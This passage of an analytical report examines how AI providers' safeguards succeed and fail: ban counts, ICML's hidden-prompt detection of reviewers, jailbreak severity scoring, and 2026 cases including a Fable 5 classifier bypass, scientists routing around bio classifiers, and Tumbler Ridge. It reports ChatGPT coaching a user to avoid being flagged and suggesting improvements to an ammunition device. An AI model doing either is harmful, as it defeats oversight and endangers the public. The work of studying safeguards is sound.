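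Some wrongful bans never enter the appeal figures because the provider reverses them itself. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) records that on 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored access to users it had incorrectly suspended, in an incident that lasted under three hours. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, the user Madbaron (2026) complained that people who waited during a mass suspension got their accounts back, while those who had already appealed and lost did not. OpenAI's staff replied that this user's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it. Nobody outside the company can tell who was right. But the staff confirmed that support could not reopen a case after a final decision on appeal, so any mistake at that stage would probably be permanent.

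Social media platforms overturn a much larger share of contested decisions than AI providers do. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. These decisions include removed posts as well as closed accounts, so the higher rates do not show that AI providers ban people more accurately. Appeals Centre Europe's rate may be higher than the platforms' own partly because users take only their best cases to an outside body.

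An outside body could estimate the accuracy of an AI provider's bans much better by reviewing a random sample of them, including bans that nobody appealed. The EU may be able to request more information of this kind. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* describes new duties for ChatGPT, including assessing risks to users' fundamental rights, and new powers for the European Commission to investigate the service.

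### Why more bans may not mean less misuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against one large network of fake accounts. Anthropic may also be counting bans for more reasons. Its reports up to August 2025 mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while those from January 2026 also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The company does not divide the total by reason, so the reports do not show how many accounts belonged to people trying to cause harm and how many to ordinary users in unsupported regions.

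The number of banned accounts can also be far higher than the number of people behind them. The network described earlier, which resold access to Anthropic's models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If 500 such networks each lost 20,000 accounts in six months, that would be 10 million bans affecting only 500 organisations.

A ban usually follows a violation, so the misuse that led to it may already have succeeded. A successful policy may also reduce the number of bans. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a service in a particular way if no rule prohibited it, and the provider bans 60% of those who break the rule. The provider would close 600 accounts if the rule deterred nobody, but only 300 if it deterred half of the 1,000.

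### A rule that reviewers had accepted

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review each other's papers, collected unusually clear data on how people break a written AI rule. For its 2026 meeting, it placed each reviewer under one of two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing, and Policy B allowed them for tasks such as understanding the paper and polishing the review.

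*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers violated Policy A by using a language model in 795 reviews. All of them had chosen Policy A or said that they would accept either policy, and all had explicitly agreed to follow Policy A. They also had reason to expect a penalty, since ICML's *LLM Policy* states that a violation could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Ignorance of the rule can therefore explain few of these cases, though it is a plausible excuse for people who never read terms of service.

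To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in the file of each submitted paper, where a human reader would not see it. A language model given the file would usually follow the instruction and include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers chose each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 10 billion pairs. They checked by hand every review that contained both.

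This method was designed to avoid false positives. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would wrongly flag even one review under Policy A. A content classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges would, on average, wrongly flag about five in 10,000 reviews.

The method probably missed many violations, however. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If that rate held, the 795 detected reviews were part of a total of up to about 1,000 in which the reviewer gave the paper to a model and copied the answer. Reviewers could also remove the phrases by rewriting the text, and the technique was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may have caught only the most careless violators.

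The 795 reviews were about 1% of all the conference's reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed to use a language model. The detected violation rate among reviewers who had accepted the ban must therefore be higher. If Policy A covered half of all reviews, the rate would be about 2%, and if it covered a fifth, about 5%. Judging how well the rule worked would also require knowing how many of the same reviewers would have used a language model without it.

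The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the violators were the designated reviewers for those papers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Such penalties would be hard to justify if the detector often flagged innocent people, so it made sense to miss many violations in order to almost never accuse someone wrongly.

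### Verifying professionals

Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage policies. Without an exemption, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards in good faith could lose their account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce these policies disproportionately against such research.

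A verification scheme, such as the Cyber Verification Program, lets the provider consider who is asking. A better classifier or a narrower rule can prevent blocks on harmless biology questions, but only information about the user can distinguish an authorised security tester from an extortionist who sends the same request.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 identical requests for code that exploits a flaw, 900 from authorised testers and 100 from attackers. Without more information, no threshold can separate them, so the provider must either block them all and wrongly refuse 900 testers, or allow them all and miss 100 attackers. If it verifies 80% of the testers and mistakenly verifies 2% of the attackers, it can allow 720 legitimate requests and two harmful ones, though it would still block the other 180 testers.

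A passport confirms who an applicant is, and an employer can confirm the applicant's job, but neither shows that the owner of a computer system has agreed to have it tested. To check that, the provider would have to examine a contract for each test, which would be slow and would require testers to disclose their clients. A provider that verifies people only once accepts that some may misuse their access or that someone may steal a verified account.

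Applicants must spend time on the application, give up some privacy and wait for an answer, so the scheme is little help to a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack. A large security firm can prove its credentials easily, while an independent researcher or a student may have no employer to vouch for them. The scheme could therefore reduce wrongful blocks overall but leave the remaining ones concentrated among people without an institution.

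Biologists face a similar problem. After its August update, Anthropic still sent questions about virology and toxicology to a weaker model, although many people who ask them work in hospitals and universities. A provider could verify a virologist's employer and laboratory. But one mistaken approval could do far more harm in biology than in cybersecurity, so the provider might reasonably demand stronger proof and still refuse the most dangerous requests.

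### Licences for downloadable models

Every enforcement step described so far depends on the provider's control of the service. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The licence can still forbid fraud, but the developer is unlikely to learn of a violation unless a victim or the police trace the fraud back to the model.

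Even then, the developer may be unable to enforce the licence in court. Licences for open models usually rely on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. People also pass models on, and Klyman cites an argument that under one common family of licences, the first recipient has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next, and the developer cannot sue the later recipient directly. On that reading, the developer could not use the licence to sue a fraudster who got a modified copy from a third party.

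Developers of open models nevertheless listed more prohibited uses than developers of closed ones, an average of 24.5 compared with 20. Klyman suggests that a long list may be less of a burden for them because they often can't enforce it against individual users. Another possible reason is that many of them copy a standard licence with a long list of restrictions.

These clauses may still influence companies, whose lawyers worry about being sued, and people who would rather follow the rules. They can also affect customers of a cloud company that hosts the open model, because that company can monitor requests and close accounts under its own policy. The licence has the least effect on someone who runs the model privately and intends to cause harm.

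### What expert surveys measure

Neither ban counts nor licences show how much misuse a policy prevents, and most existing surveys and reviews do not provide expert comparisons of the safeguards. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) counts how many of the 831 mitigations described earlier fall into each category. The largest category, operational process controls, has 295 entries and includes usage policies. The largest subcategory, testing and auditing, has 127. The researchers warn that these counts do not necessarily reflect a measure's importance or how widely organisations have adopted it.

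The MIT database draws on 13 documents, including a 2024 work by Uuk and colleagues on effective mitigations for systemic risks from general-purpose AI. It records only a name and description for each measure, so it doesn't show which measures experts considered highly effective and which they doubted. Many entries also omit the risk the measure is meant to reduce, so a single effectiveness rating for each would mean little.

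In another document in the collection, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked leaders from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 safety practices. The MIT researchers report that 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice, and that many apparently did not know what the term meant. An expert can agree that companies should publish a usage policy while believing that it prevents very little misuse.

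A more useful survey would have each expert estimate, for one kind of misuse and one kind of user, how many attempts a policy and a classifier would each prevent and how much legitimate work each would obstruct. For example, it could cover novices seeking help with phishing emails on a service that bans accounts after three confirmed violations. Researchers could then compare the estimates for classifiers with red-team results, though they would have no comparable data for policies.

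## Cases in which one safeguard was relied on or failed

Error rates, ban totals and surveys mostly describe one safeguard at a time, while a case history can follow a single user or kind of misuse past several. Five cases from 2026 left a fairly detailed public record, although the companies involved supplied much of it. The cases became public because something went wrong or caused a dispute, so they can't show how often safeguards fail. They are better evidence of how a failure happens and which other safeguards were working at the time.

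### Grok: a written ban without an effective block

At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users could alter a photograph of a real person with a short written instruction. According to The New York Times (2026), many users asked Grok to remove clothing from pictures of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

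These users were probably breaking X's terms of service, which prohibit non-consensual sexualised content, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*. Neither the rule nor any filter xAI had in place stopped them.

Outsiders could count the images because they were public. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, The New York Times found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. That count includes harmless images. CCDH, the group that tested OpenAI's reporting form, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those showed children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

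The first figure, about 65% of all images, is precise because the sample was large, but it depends on what CCDH counted as sexualised. The figure for children is less precise because the sample contained only 101 such images, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. Sampling error alone would allow a true total from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither figure is a count of violations, since it is impossible to tell from an image whether the person in it agreed to the edit.

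On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X responded by limiting image generation through Grok on X to paying users. This engineered control restricted who could request images, but not what they could request. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. A block protects only the routes to a model on which the company installs it, and Engadget reports that the separate Grok app still produced such images after that date.

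The first step, a paywall, significantly reduced the number of images, according to The New York Times. The Centre for Information Resilience likewise concludes that even basic safeguards can be effective against this kind of abuse. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of image counts before and after the change. A paywall also removes harmless images, so a lower total does not show that a smaller share was abusive. Users may also have lost interest in a new feature, and some may have become more careful after several countries banned Grok and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation.

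Sexualised edits are easier for a filter to catch than most misuse, because the photograph and the instruction together contain nearly everything that makes the request harmful, except whether the subject consented. X's later rule avoids the need to determine consent by blocking these edits for everyone, including a swimwear model editing her own picture. This is a safety margin like the one Anthropic uses for cyber requests, and here it probably inconveniences legitimate users only slightly.

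The written ban might have prevented more abuse if X had enforced it faster. The Centre for Information Resilience analysed posts collected on 7 January and found that a group of prolific users had produced a substantial part of the abuse. It also found at least partial location data for 20 of the most frequent offenders. Suspending such accounts early could have reduced the volume without any new filter. The case is poor evidence about written rules in general, because this rule had little visible enforcement and the service had just made the forbidden act much easier. The number of people the rule deterred is also unknown, because they posted nothing.

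### The Pentagon contracts: two views of what should bind a customer

A month later, two AI companies disagreed publicly about how to restrict the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Anthropic had worked with the government since 2024 but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using its services. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Anthropic said no punishment would change its position and that it would challenge such a label in court. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

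OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that other AI developers had reduced or removed their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It argues that its own arrangement protects better because it combines several layers. OpenAI lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The table shows the layers meant to prevent these uses and the probable limits of each.

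| Layer | Kind of control | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only through the cloud | Engineered | Running the model on a drone or other device in the field | Using the model to write software that later runs on the drone |
| Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Engineered | Requests that reveal a forbidden purpose | Analysis that reads like ordinary office work |
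| OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearance | Procedural | Uses that they observe and object to | Uses that nobody shows them |
| Contract terms | Procedural | Uses that both sides agree are forbidden | Uses on which the two sides read the terms differently |

The main doubt about the classifiers is whether they can distinguish surveillance or weapons work from ordinary analysis. Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine travel records, phone numbers and addresses into a timeline of one person's movements. That person might be a foreign spy or an American who attended a protest. A classifier given only the text could not distinguish the two cases, for the same reason it cannot recognise a hired security tester.

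Evidence from another company's customers supports this doubt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a buyer at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The buyer asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane". The buyer was hiding the purpose, which an American official might have no reason to do. But even an honest description of the task would not help a classifier much if the dispute is over whether the task is lawful.

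The same report shows a limit of cloud-only access. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on the weapon itself. However, a freelance team in Russia used Claude over the internet to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The drones would carry a different, smaller model that could select targets and order detonation without a human. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto development boards. Restricting a model to the cloud prevents it from flying the drone, but users can still ask it to help build something else that will. OpenAI's classifiers might stop such a request, but its announcement gives no error rates for them.

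The contract's published wording allows the Department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This restriction would loosen whenever the Department relaxed its policy, unless the contract fixed the policy as it stood at signing. OpenAI says the contract does this, but the published excerpt gives a date only for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, not for its other rules.

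On 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI announced new contract wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI had just argued that its technical layers set its contract apart, but the first safeguard it publicly strengthened was the contract's wording. The amendment also depends on words like "intentionally" and "deliberately", and a classifier cannot determine intent from a request.

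The parties disagree about what Anthropic refused. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI believes its contract gives better guarantees than Anthropic's earlier one, and says Anthropic doubted that the terms it was shown would uphold its own limits. If Lewin is right, the two companies disagreed less about what to forbid than about whether wording tied to existing law was enough when backed by classifiers and staff.

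The threat of termination may also deter a powerful customer less. A provider loses one subscription when it bans a fraudster, but it may lose far more when it terminates a contract with its own government, as Anthropic's treatment suggests. A customer that can demand different contract terms can also demand different classifier thresholds. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards, which would address this for as long as it can hold to that position.

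Nobody has reported that either company's arrangement failed or that it stopped a forbidden use. The dispute therefore shows what each company was willing to rely on, but not which arrangement works better. Outsiders may never see evidence of that because the work is classified.

### Fable 5: a bypass, a withdrawal and a stricter classifier

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 began with a classifier failure that both sides acknowledged. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5.

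According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak and had received only spoken evidence of it. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

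Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its severity. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that less capable models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. It also described the bypass as narrow, because it unlocked one kind of task rather than a whole class of them, and said it had reached only into the safety margin. It said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

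This argument is strong for the demonstrated vulnerabilities. If eight other models can do the same thing, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing new. The argument is weaker on what else the technique might have unlocked, because the comparison covers only the examples in the report. The government had the report by the third day after launch and could not yet have known how far the bypass extended, so a temporary restriction would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Anthropic's reply was partly about procedure. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

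Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour and said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

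The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not measure the share of all attacks that the classifier catches. Even with that technique, someone who keeps trying may eventually get through, although Anthropic says the answers they get may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A developer that has patched one technique still does not know how many others exist.

After the repair, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, on a model whose wrongful blocks had already drawn complaints. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The threshold moved because of an outside event. Under pressure to restore access, the company accepted more false positives to stop a bypass it regarded as minor.

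The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a framework that would score each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
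- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on ease, because the company's description suggests the method took little skill. A shared scale would have let the two sides argue about particular scores, though it would not have removed the disagreement. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

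Outside researchers, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, revealed the failure. It is somewhat reassuring that well-intentioned people found it, but others may already have used the technique. One bypass also does not show that the classifiers were weak overall, because a skilled team can sometimes defeat a safeguard that blocks nearly all attacks. The sources on the failure's severity are one-sided because they come from Anthropic, which had to defend its product.

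### Life-science users who hid their location and purpose

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have helped develop weapons. Anthropic withholds their names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm. All of them used Claude from places where it is not available, and several disguised the purpose of their work. The safeguards in place were a biology classifier, a policy on supported regions, the usage policy and human investigators.

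In the first case, in May 2026, the classifier successfully blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, spread more easily and better evade the immune system, though such work could also serve vaccine research. The reviewers were worried because the application placed research on this subject at a military research institute while describing the researchers as civilians.

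The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with these requests, and a company that judged safeguards by blocks alone might have ended its investigation there. The investigators continued and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid its users' locations and used an arrangement under which Anthropic kept no record of their conversations. Its developers had also set it up so that a competitor's model received the requests Claude refused.

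Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the connections, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days under new identities. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. The classifier had worked in May, but a later version of the same project got some help because its description had changed.

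A second researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. The plan seems to have been at a very early stage. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. This may have been a success for the classifiers, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models. Fallback to a weaker model also limits the quality of the help without ending it, and its value depends on the weaker model being unable to do the job.

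The remaining three cases mostly passed the classifier. In one, a customer of an account that resold access had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposed research aimed to weaken the virus, and the classifier did not block it. A reader who learns how to remove a dangerous trait can also learn which trait to preserve. In the other two cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes such as new painkillers. One researcher told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

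The classifier allowed the toxin work by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and these users were experienced scientists working on new molecules. Blocking all their requests would also block much ordinary drug research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for advanced biology, because it cannot reliably identify a user's intent. The company now regards programmes for trusted users as the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

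Account information helped resolve cases that the text alone had left open. In the orthopoxvirus case, investigators traced the logins to connections shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. In both toxin cases, the formal ground for the ban was evasion of the regional restrictions, a clear rule the company could apply when it could not establish whether the research was dangerous.

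A person's location determines whether they may use the service, but it shows very little about whether they mean to build a weapon. A scientist in the same country who was developing an antivenom would have broken the same location rule and also lost their account. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If seven of the 35 raised real concerns, for example, banning by institution alone would affect four ordinary projects for every worrying one. A scientist with dangerous plans at an approved university would trigger none of these signals.

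Anthropic discovered these cases itself and selected them as notable examples, so they do not represent typical misuse. They also leave out anyone whom both the classifier and the investigators missed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* relies on the company's account without independently confirming it. The report is still useful evidence that safeguards cannot be judged one at a time, because in the first case the block produced the lead and only the later investigation revealed how many users were involved.

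### The Tumbler Ridge account: a flag, a ban and a decision not to call the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

According to a letter to Canada's minister for AI from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers confirmed that the user had broken the usage policy and closed the account, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral to the police.

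Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, reports that some staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders then decided against it. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, according to one of the lawsuits, the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If the plaintiffs' wording is accurate, the automated system had labelled the account with something close to what the reviewers later decided was absent.

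The detection system, the first review and the ban all worked as OpenAI had designed them to. People then applied a written standard and decided not to refer the case to police. OpenAI had a reason for setting that standard high. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports the company's concern that excessive referrals could distress young people and their families, for example if police arrived unannounced.

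A standard for referring accounts to the police works much like a classifier's threshold, and the reviewers who apply it face the same base-rate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider closes 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that ten of the users will later attack someone. Referring every account would give the police about 2,000 names for each attacker. If reviewers could narrow the list to 500 accounts that included eight of the ten, the police would receive about 60 names for each attacker but would never hear about the other two.

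The comparison leaves open whether OpenAI chose well. A wrongful referral can be frightening, but a missed attack can kill many people, and police may hold information about a person that an AI company lacks. OpenAI had begun working with experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement some months before the letter, and it relaxed the requirement that a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. The letter gives no estimate of how many harmless users the looser standard would affect.

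The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning violators did not catch. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI promised to improve this detection, periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

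Later reporting suggests that the case involved more than one mistaken human decision. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI had banned the first account over discussion of an attack on a well-known shopping centre. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter, on her second account, how to avoid being flagged again. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) covers a further report by the magazine that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and later suggested how to improve it.

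If these reports are accurate, at least four safeguards failed: the referral decision, the check for returning users and, on the second account, the model's trained refusals and whatever classifiers were meant to flag the conversations. These failures were related, because once OpenAI failed to recognise the returning user, its staff had no reason to read her new conversations in light of the old ones.

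Outsiders have had to use the courts and regulators to learn most of this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI challenged the order in court. A judge in the families' California lawsuits rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and set 8 December for their release, with some redactions. Until then, accounts of their contents come mainly from a magazine and from parties to the litigation.

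Nobody can tell from this case whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police might have intervened, or they might have visited and found no grounds to act. The case is also known only because of its outcome. If OpenAI had chosen not to refer a hundred similar users who harmed nobody, those decisions would have attracted no attention, but a fair judgement of the old standard would have to include them.

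### The cases by point of failure

| Point of failure | Case | What worked | How the problem came to light | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban, with no effective filter and little visible enforcement | Grok image editing | Later technical limits on X, at least partly | The images were public and outsiders counted them | Access for paying users only, then a block on revealing edits of real people |
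| None reported; the companies disagreed over what to rely on | Pentagon contracts | Unknown | A public dispute between Anthropic and the government | Extra contract wording on domestic surveillance |
| Classifier, against one technique | Fable 5 | By Anthropic's account, the safety margin kept the bypass away from more harmful tasks | Amazon researchers reported it | A stricter classifier, with more wrongful blocks |
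| Classifier's scope, and bans that users evaded | Life-science users | Blocks on the subjects that the classifier covered; investigation of accounts | A classifier block in one case, and investigations by Anthropic | Bans, shared findings and a move towards trusted-user programmes |
| Human decision not to refer, then failure to recognise a returning user | Tumbler Ridge | Detection, first review and closure of the first account | The attack, followed by journalism and lawsuits | Looser referral criteria and a promise of better detection of returning users |
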